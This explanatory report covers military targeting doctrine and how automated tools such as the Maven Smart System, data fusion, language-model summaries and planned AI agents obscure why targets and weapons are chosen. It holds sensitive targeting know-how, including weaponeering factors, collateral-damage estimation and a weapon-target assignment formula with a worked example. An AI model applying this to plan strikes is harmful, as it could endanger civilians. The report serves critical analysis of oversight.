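# Preserving human understanding of target selection in automated military targeting

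## How is a military target chosen, and what should the person who approves it know?

In military targeting, a staff selects targets, ranks them and matches a response to each one. Armed forces now give parts of this work to software that searches surveillance data for possible targets, ranks them and proposes a weapon. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person formally makes. That person may not know why the software flagged a target or paired it with a particular weapon. How much this matters depends on what an approver ought to know, and the best evidence on that is the process that human staffs developed before they had this software.

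Much of the written doctrine for that process is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets doctrine for American forces that combine several services, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) does the same for the alliance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), since revised, specify what a target's file must contain. But the detailed American manual for strikes at short notice, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. Doctrine also describes how the work should be done, and *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) is a better guide to how it is done in practice. Ekelhof, a legal scholar, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, from intelligence officers to commanders.

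The United States defines a target as an "entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that a commander might act against. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. A target matters because of its function, so a warehouse matters because of what the enemy keeps in it, and how much it matters depends on how far its loss would advance the commander's objectives. An effect is the change the commander wants to cause, such as destroying, disabling or delaying something, and it need not involve explosives. NATO's definition of a target is broader and includes people whose attitudes the alliance hopes to shift. The United States has entered a formal reservation on this point.

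### The targeting cycle

Both American and NATO doctrine divide targeting into a repeating cycle of six phases, and staffs often run several phases at once. The table follows NATO's version. In the American version, a draft of the ranked list appears one phase earlier.

| Phase | Who does the work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and guidance | The joint force commander and planning staff, within limits from political leaders | The targeting annex to the operation plan |
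| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff build the case; a board under the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, rules on it | Target folders, the joint target list, the restricted target list, additions to the no-strike list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists and certified collateral damage analysts | Weapon options, damage estimates, a draft ranked list |
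| 4. Commander's decision | The commander, with a coordination board | The approved ranked list, with a share for each component |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Air, land, sea and special operations commands and their units | Orders to units, then the strike |
| 6. Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Damage assessments, advice on striking again |

Ekelhof's main point about this cycle is that people choose a target well before anyone releases a weapon. In older usage, and still in many news reports, "targeting" means the attack itself, but she found a chain of decisions running through all six phases. She estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the work. The officer who signs in phase 4 therefore depends on reasoning that other people did, sometimes months earlier, and can know only what they wrote down or can explain.

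Target selection starts with an aim. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where member governments are represented, approves broad target sets such as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the political guidance into military objectives and decides how the staff will measure progress towards them. Ekelhof reports that this guidance is often broad and vague. That is a problem for the people who carry out the later steps, because each step has to refer back to it.

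### Target development, vetting and validation

In target development, analysts establish what a thing is, what it does for the enemy and why acting on it would help. They begin with the whole system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use petroleum as an example: wells feed pipelines and pumping stations, these feed refineries, and the refineries fill storage tanks that supply the users. For each part, analysts ask how critical and how vulnerable it is. Their measures include "depth", the time between disrupting a target and seeing a measurable change in the system's output, and "recuperation", the time and cost the enemy would need to restore the function. Another is "cushion", how much disruption the target can absorb and still work. A strike on a plant with a large cushion may do heavy damage without stopping it from working. The analysis can take many months, and Ekelhof argues that staffs should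 start it in peacetime, though governments find it awkward to study countries they are not fighting.

Work on each target then proceeds in stages. NATO's first stage must supply the target's identification, location, function, significance and description. In the second, analysts assess how losing the target would affect the enemy's system and how the enemy might compensate. The last stage adds precise coordinates and the other data a weapon needs.

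During this process, the target goes through two checks, vetting and validation. Vetting tests whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. Validation tests whether the target serves the commander's aim and whether the force may strike it under the law of war and its own rules of engagement.

In the sample folders that accompany the 2016 standards, agencies vet a target by voting. One folder covers a fictional shipping company that moves arms for a terrorist group. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, concurs but makes a small correction of the kind that lives can depend on. It says that the "unidentified area" on the graphic is a recreation area and should be relabeled and counted among the collateral concerns.

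Vetting is optional in the 2018 American doctrine. A commander can ask for it where there is a high risk that analysts have mistaken what the target does, or where civilians may use it too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. An agency's objection does not bind the commander. NATO dropped the term from the 2021 edition of its doctrine because it treats vetting as a national responsibility. It relies instead on "quality control", in which intelligence staff at least one command level above the task force check the accuracy of the target intelligence. Ekelhof argues that staffs should vet every target before they nominate it, because target analysis takes so long that the facts can change in the meantime, and skipping the step could lead to mistaken and unlawful strikes. The strain on agencies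 is a real concern, but vetting only the risky cases depends on staffs being able to tell in advance which targets they have got wrong.

A board validates each target. According to Ekelhof, its members ask whether the target meets the commander's objectives and intent, whether it is consistent with the law and the rules of engagement, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, what the risks of collateral damage are, and what would follow from not attacking it. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools, embassies of countries outside the conflict and other protected places belong on the no-strike list, which is separate from the target lists.

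### Choosing the means

Weaponeering means calculating which weapon to use, how many, and how to deliver them so that they will probably achieve the intended effect. Specialists use models to predict either a weapon's effectiveness or the number of weapons needed, based on the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and delivery details such as altitude and angle of fall. American specialists are normally expected to prepare several solutions for each target or aimpoint, ranked by effectiveness, so a commander who asks about alternatives should be able to see some. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that these figures apply only to a specific situation and that minor variations can make them inaccurate.

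A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. Certified analysts produce it, and NATO, which has no method of its own, normally uses the American one. In a sample entry for a missile target, the analyst estimates 13 casualties by day and 20 by night, records a mosque 432 feet away, and warns that the ground commander must make sure no civilians are in the area. Both NATO and the Joint Chiefs insist that the estimate is not a substitute for the commander's decision. The commander still has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, which is a legal judgement.

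By phase 4 the specialists have condensed each bulky folder into a short brief. Planners present the ranked list to the commander and explain their selections, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. The units should then receive the reasoning too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff think the people who plan the mission do better work when they have "detailed insights into the reasoning that resulted in their unit tasking". The doctrine also warns that without that reasoning, a unit can hit the right target at the right time and still not achieve the objective, because nobody properly linked the effect to the objective.

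### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time available determines how much of this happens before a strike. In deliberate targeting, the staff plans actions against known targets. It schedules some for a fixed time and prepares others to be carried out on call. Dynamic targeting deals with opportunities that arise during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Some of these targets were already on a list but were not selected for the current cycle, and others were unexpected.

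For dynamic targets, the force follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation, weaponeering and the collateral damage estimate take place during the "target" step. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete nearly the whole sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process. NATO's targeting procedures do not cover close combat or self-defence.

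The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but they accept that a staff may know less about a dynamic target before the strike. A target is fully developed when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. How much is enough is partly a matter of judgement, and people in a hurry will accept less.

### The target folder and the four questions

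Staff should record what they learn about a target in its target folder, now an electronic file of linked pages. The 2016 standards set eight categories for the folder. The heading identifies and locates the target and gives the dates of the original work and the last update. The summary covers the target's significance and function, its critical elements, what analysts expect to happen if the force acts against it, nearby civilian concerns, and any intelligence the force would lose by striking. It also lists the sources, with a serial number, originator and date for each report. The other six categories hold imagery and other supporting material, weaponeering and damage estimates, assessments after a strike, associated people and places, the commander's objectives, and related information. NATO also wants formal records of the decision and of the advice behind it.

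An approver understands a target if he or she can answer four questions about it:

1. What is this target?
2. How do we know, and how recently?
3. Why does striking it serve the aim?
4. Why this effect and this means, and not another or none?

In an invented example, a fuel depot with twelve storage tanks and a pump house stands on the edge of a town. The commander wants to keep an enemy armoured brigade away from a river that friendly forces will cross next week.

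With a good folder, the approver can answer the first question quickly. The depot stores diesel and supplies the brigade, a bus company and the town's hospital. Because it has both military and civilian users, it is a dual-use facility, and every later step requires more care.

On the second, the approver finds two satellite images, an intercepted order and a report from an informant, all dated. The newest image is two days old and shows army tankers loading. The information about the hospital comes only from the informant's report, which dates from last spring. The approver can now see that this information is weak and ask for it to be checked again before deciding.

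Answering the third question requires the measures from the petroleum example. The brigade carries fuel for three days, so a strike now would begin to stop it on the fourth, in time for the crossing. The enemy would need about three weeks to replace the pumps, and no other depot is close enough to supply the brigade in the meantime. If the brigade had a month's fuel in reserve, the depot would still be a real target, but striking it would not affect the crossing.

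For the fourth, the planners recommend one small bomb on the pump house, at night, when the site is empty. Burning the tanks would deny the enemy the fuel for longer, but the fire could reach the nearest houses, and friendly forces hope to use the depot themselves within a month. Cutting the road would delay the tankers by a day. Doing nothing would let the brigade reach the river. The hospital has two weeks of diesel in its own tank. With these reasons in front of them, an approver can disagree with the recommendation. Ekelhof describes a similar case in which a strike on the wrong point of an oil refinery could start a large fire, endanger the population and ruin the plant for good. She quotes the rule of thumb "You buy what you break". Planners may need a refinery expert to avoid such damage.

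A thin folder on the same depot might say only "fuel storage facility, in use by enemy forces, two 500-pound bombs." Even if all of that were true, the approver could answer only the first question and would have to guess at the other three.

Now suppose a drone crew spots six tankers leaving the depot, and the approver has twenty minutes. Earlier work on the depot already answers most of the third question, because the brigade still needs the fuel. The answer to the second has to come from what the crew can see now, and nobody has had time to compare many weapons. Dynamic targeting can meet the standard when it can draw on earlier deliberate work, but this is much harder for an unexpected target without such work.

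The paperwork does the least to answer the fourth question. The 2016 standards provide for "suggested weaponeering" but have no separate heading for the options the staff rejected or for the case for leaving the target alone, although the latter is among Ekelhof's validation questions. Unless someone writes these reasons down or briefs them, only the specialists know them. The third question can also go partly unanswered. In the specimen folder on the shipping company, the analysts expect the loss of the company to disrupt the group's shipments for a few weeks to several months, but they list the military and political advantages as "currently unknown".

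### The record before AI

Human targeting often failed this standard long before armed forces used AI for any of it. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office. An intelligence officer had miscalculated its position from street addresses, the databases used to check for such mistakes did not contain the embassy's correct location, and the target passed review. Everyone in the chain could have answered the first two questions, but their answers would have been wrong.

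Work pressure also harms target selection. Ekelhof quotes a US Air Force warning that staff caught up in the daily routine can lose sight of the objectives, until execution becomes "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". That is a failure on the third question, and it can happen even when the intelligence is correct. She also describes how a force that did too little analysis before a war can run out of prepared targets within the first days or weeks, and then merely react to whatever appears.

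The American standards show signs of the same trouble. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, points to a sentence in bold type acknowledging that poor diligence in target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions". Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reports another rule, that a folder without collateral damage considerations and a statement of the intelligence at stake is incomplete and should not go to vetting. Presumably some incomplete folders had already gone. Even in the shipping-company specimen, the target has completed vetting although the imagery agency notes that the collateral damage considerations are missing.

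Target folders are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often approvers knew less than they should have. Any targeting software should be compared with this uneven record rather than with an approver who knew everything. Still, even when the human process went wrong, someone had a reason for choosing the target. After the Belgrade bombing, investigators could find the officer who had located the building and ask how he or she had done it.

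## Which steps have been automated, and how do the reasons for a target get lost?

Armed forces have automated parts of target development. Software now finds and ranks possible targets, combines reports from different sources, and summarises intelligence for the people who decide. The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Most claims about its speed and accuracy come from the officials who run it or the company that sells it.

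### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 with a single task, watching drone video. Analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days looking for small signs of a threat, Cameron Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record*. Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and his office runs Maven. The project's engineers trained computer vision models, which recognise objects in images, to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google was the original technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its role in targeting. Palantir took its place, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm.

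Stanley says good image recognition was not enough, because analysts still had to work with slides and eight unconnected screens. The present system therefore relies on data fusion, joining records from different sources that seem to be about the same thing. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the inputs. Maven combines them into one shared picture of the battlefield. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

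An object-detection model draws a box around anything in an image that it classes as, say, a vehicle or a launcher, and attaches a label. On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. The models learned to label objects from images that people had prepared by hand, about 150,000 by the end of 2017 and at least four million later.

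Commanders can then ask for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Klare reports that Maven can also review damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. It also proposes which unit and munition to use. A human staff bases its ranking on slow analysis of the enemy's system. Klare doesn't report how the software calculates importance, so an outsider can't tell whether its rankings are based on any similar analysis.

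The newest layer is large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which summarise reports and answer questions about them. In September 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Maven, predicted that by June 2026 the system would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence.

Palantir denies that AI picks the targets. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said "That's not what's happening" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Officially, a person still approves each strike. But Ekelhof found that even in an all-human process, most of the choosing happens before that approval, and Maven is used in those earlier steps.

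### The Iran war and Maven's growth

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Staffs had presumably prepared some of these targets long before the war. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling the strikes and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but he does not define either one.

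Sankar gave a more exact figure, saying that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent about four hours of labour on each strike, compared with about 14 seconds now. Nobody can read a target folder in 14 seconds, so the person has to trust that somebody checked the target earlier or that the software got it right.

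The war brought Maven many more users. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. In May, Stanley reported a four-fold rise and a total of "over 50 thousand", which doesn't fit Mazol's January figure, so the two officials are probably counting different things. Stanley would like more than three million users.

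The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licensing on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). All of its commands can now use the system (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard included Maven in a modernisation plan in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has also taken over from "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

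In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling for Maven to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formal, lasting program with its own place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. In May Stanley said the transition was still under way. Harper, reporting on the user numbers eight days before the deadline, mentioned the order but did not say it had been carried out. In November 2026 the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

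### The language models Maven uses now

Anthropic's Claude model became part of Maven in late 2024 and reportedly powered it at the start of the Iran war. Maven no longer uses it. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk when talks failed.

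On 10 September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Later that month a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which others can download and run. He added that users who build AI applications choose which model to use.

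This variety of models makes a summary harder to judge. Two officers who ask about the same building may get answers from different models. An officer who learned by February what Claude tended to leave out can't assume Grok leaves out the same things.

### Plans for AI agents

The Pentagon also wants software that looks for targets without waiting for a request. On 25 June 2026 it unveiled Agent Network, one of seven projects in the AI strategy it published in January. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. In the announcement, quoted by Defense One (2026), the Pentagon promised that the agents will "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". It also said that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

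The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific and Southern commands among the project's partners. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, includes "predictive targeting" among the planned uses. Stanley's office, the CDAO, says the project ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

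Agents that offer a commander options have already done part of the selection. If they go through ten thousand reports and present three possible targets, the commander chooses among three and never learns why the agents left out the others. The Pentagon could still truthfully say that the commander had made every decision.

### How the reasons get lost

Data fusion can hide the evidence for what a target is. An intercepted call, a satellite image and an informant's report each have an origin and a date, and can be wrong in different ways. Fusion combines them into one score. An approver who sees 0.87 can't tell whether it rests on three strong sources or one strong source and two weak ones, or whether the informant was only repeating what somebody said on the intercepted call. Software can keep these details available behind the score, as a target folder would, but a user with 14 seconds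 won't open them.

A doubtful database entry can come to be treated as fact. Suppose an analyst records a compound as a barracks in 2012 on the strength of one doubtful report. The doubt is recorded only in the analyst's notes, while the database entry reads "barracks". Years later, fusion software links that entry to a new image of trucks at the gate and gives the result a current date. If the result is then copied into a second list, the original entry seems to have independent support. Out-of-date maps are the most likely cause of the American strike on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed that a wrong location can pass through a human process unnoticed, and automation can spread such an error to more lists, faster.

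Replacing many systems with one may also remove some accidental protection, since an analyst comparing two databases by hand sometimes notices that they disagree. New data sources bring a similar risk. Stanley reports that his teams met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, which leaves little time to check the data's reliability.

Engineers make some of the important choices before an operation begins. When people label training images, somebody must decide whether a pickup truck with men in the back counts as a military vehicle. Somebody also sets the threshold, the score above which an object appears on the screen as a possible target. With a low threshold, the system shows more real targets and more false ones. Setting the threshold is in effect a decision about how much error to accept. Commanders might expect to make that decision themselves, but the person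 approving a target sees only a yellow box on the screen.

The box also looks the same whether the model is working well or badly. In her 2026 book on Project Maven, the journalist Katrina Manson puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Her figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Airwars findings.

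Even a correct detection may give an approver very little information about a target. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi describes the three men inside as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, as it was built to do, but the commander could not learn from it who was inside or where they were going.

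Several people can also look at a target without any of them checking it. The engineer expects an analyst to verify whatever the model flags. The analyst assumes the software has already compared the sources, the lawyer accepts the analyst's identification, and the commander sees that everyone has approved. Human staffs have this weakness too, though an agency that votes on a target at least has to commit to an answer. In Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias.

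A command may not know afterwards whether software was involved in a strike. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon eventually admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used in those strikes, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026).

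In time, analysts may lose the ability to build a target themselves. People learn to tell a barracks from a school by comparing images, reading doubtful reports and having a superior send back their folders. If one person does the work of fifty, far fewer people get that practice, and some of them will later supervise the software. The US Army announced in March 2026 that it would build Maven into its training, so new officers may never do the work without it. An official discussing the Pentagon's general chatbot service told Vincent that staff who have not run a product through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". It is reasonable to want staff to learn a new skill, but nobody in that office has to show that they can still do the work unaided. So far the loss of skill is a prediction based on staffing and training policy, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the other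 losses.

### A list that is more than half wrong

An invented example shows how much a score can leave out. Suppose a force screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. (Israel reportedly scored people in Gaza with a system called Lavender.) The software catches 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, so the list contains:

- 90 percent of 2,000 fighters, or 1,800 people
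- 2 percent of 98,000 civilians, or 1,960 people

That makes 3,760 names, 52 percent of them civilians. The software is rarely wrong about any one civilian, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter. When the base rate, the share of fighters in the population, is low, even a small error rate can put many mistakes on a list.

A supplier could truthfully call this system 97.8 percent accurate, since it classifies 97,840 of the 100,000 people correctly. Software that flagged nobody would classify 98,000 correctly, which is slightly better. A reviewer who hears that the system "catches 90 percent" may also think that a person on the list is 90 percent likely to be a fighter, when the actual likelihood is 48 percent.

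Small changes to the example make a large difference to the list:

| Situation | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Fighters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| Only 200 of the 100,000 people are fighters | 180 | 1,996 | 8% |
| A stricter threshold catches 60% of fighters and flags 0.2% of civilians | 1,200 | 196 | 86% |
| A second, independent source with the original error rates must agree | 1,620 | 39 | 98% |
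| The second source only repeats the first | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |

A reviewer who sees only a score can't tell which of these rows applies. If the force moves the same software to a quieter district, a name that was about as likely to be right as wrong is now probably a mistake, even with the same score. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between a list that includes nearly 2,000 civilians and one that includes nearly 200 but misses another 600 fighters.

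The last two rows show why provenance (where information came from and what has happened to it since) matters. Before screening, the odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 49. A flag is 45 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian (90 percent divided by 2 percent), so it raises the odds to 45 to 49, a probability of 48 percent. An independent second flag multiplies the odds by 45 again, to 2,025 to 49, or 98 percent, but if the second flag is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 48 percent. The screen could show two sources agreeing in both cases, so the reviewer needs to see the origin of each report to tell them apart.

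Human reviewers can fail to be independent in the same way. If three reviewers each separately spot half of the civilians who reach them, 245 of the 1,960 stay on the list. If the second and third simply accept the first's verdict, 980 stay, and each still has three approvals on file.

### Does automation make targeting more accurate?

The same numbers can also support automation. A truly independent second source would raise the share of fighters from 48 to 98 percent, and software is better than tired people at searching a huge store of records for one. Software can also look for civilians. Engineers could train a model to recognise playgrounds as well as launchers, or have it count the people near a building shortly before a strike. Software could also check each target against the no-strike list whenever the target or the list changes. A human reviewer caught the unlabelled recreation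 area in the shipping-company folder, and a good detector could make that kind of check on every target.

People have also made deadly mistakes without automated help. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes American strikes that killed 42 staff and patients at a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the main problem is the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets, with or without AI, and that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

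Stanley goes further, saying AI can sift data "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". His statement includes no error rates to support this. An analyst alone is also a weak comparison, because doctrine calls for a team, a quality check and a board. When Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, questioned Palantir, a spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

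On 18 November 2026 the two organisations published Shabibi's study of Maven's early use in Somalia, which The Intercept titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase for American special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

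Bot Mutiny reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths went with the increase in strikes. At the earlier period's rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of 0.52 deaths per strike. Chance could plausibly explain the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. The growth in the number of strikes is much too large for chance to explain, and it is consistent with one of Maven's purposes, which was to find more targets more quickly. Even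 if software made each strike somewhat more accurate, civilian deaths could still rise if the force struck far more often.

But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm.

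The growth in strikes may also have begun too early for Maven to explain all of it. The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If that count uses the same definitions as the study, most of the 64 strikes in the "before" period happened in 2017, after the change of administration but before the software arrived.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. His study therefore doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths or rule out that it prevented some, since under looser rules the toll might have been higher without it. But the evidence from Somalia doesn't support the claim that Maven's early years made American strikes safer for civilians.

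The Somalia case is also weak evidence about the software of 2026, because the models used there belonged to Maven's first generation. They may still have worked better in Somalia than elsewhere, since engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The users may also have been less careful than in other wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known conflicts.

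The American military disputes the casualty figures. By February 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. But its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Two acknowledged casualties are too few for a before-and-after comparison using the official record.

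Later years will be harder to study. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year.

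## How does software choose the weapon or effect, and what can the commander not see?

Once a target is on the list, somebody has to decide what to do about it and what to use. This is the last of the approver's four questions, and the answers to it in target folders were the weakest of the four even when people did all the work. Software now proposes much of the answer.

### From an effect to a choice of means

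A staff first decides what effect it wants, such as destroying a radar or silencing it for an hour, and then looks for a unit and a munition that can produce it. For a planned target, the effect is already in the attack guidance matrix, a table that tells units how to treat each type of target, but an unexpected target may have no entry. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, calls the matching of a target to an effect "solution pairing". For unexpected targets, it treats this step as a search for the "best shooter", an optimisation problem that AI can solve very quickly. Software built this way would take the effect as given, so it would not settle whether to destroy the radar or only silence it.

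Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender weighs the most suitable ordnance, flying time, each aircraft's payload and the location of friendly forces, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target and compares available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same interface can show where civilians are, but neither list of factors includes expected civilian harm. The system may leave that to a separate collateral damage estimate, but a user who compares options by speed and fuel may already prefer one before seeing the estimate.

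In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) judge software better suited to allocation than to weaponeering. They think AI tools are "unlikely to reliably perform weaponeering", which still needs experienced people. They consider software ideal for allocation, which means sharing out aircraft, crews and weapons among all the planned missions. They compare allocation to parcel delivery, with bases as warehouses and targets as addresses, though this comparison leaves out the decision whether to strike a target at all. American air planners work on a 72-hour cycle, in which allocation takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut that to perhaps a few hours, including human review.

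### The weapon-target assignment problem

Allocation has a classic mathematical form, which researchers have studied since 1958. Each target has a value, and each weapon has some chance of destroying each target. The task, as Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state it, is to assign the weapons so that the total expected value of the surviving targets is as small as possible. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write this as:

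$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every weapon } i$$

- $M$ is the number of weapons and $N$ the number of targets; $i$ labels a weapon and $j$ a target.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$.
- $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$, and 0 if it doesn't.

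The product (Π) gives the chance that a target survives everything sent against it, assuming each weapon succeeds or fails independently. The sum (Σ) adds up the surviving value across all targets. The condition on the right assigns each weapon to exactly one target.

Take a radar worth 10 and a supply truck worth 4. A missile has a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.9 chance against the truck. An armed drone has chances of 0.5 and 0.7. There are four possible assignments:

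| Assignment | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|
| Missile to radar, drone to truck | 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2 |
| Both to radar | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 4 = 5.0 |
| Drone to radar, missile to truck | 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.4 |
| Both to truck | 10 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 10.1 |

The software would send the drone to the truck, although the missile is the better weapon against it. An officer who is approving only the truck strike can't find the reason in the truck's folder, because the choice depended on the radar. If the drone's warhead endangers more people near the truck than the missile would, they face that added danger because of a decision about a different target. Nobody could trace such connections by eye across two thousand targets, as anyone can with two.

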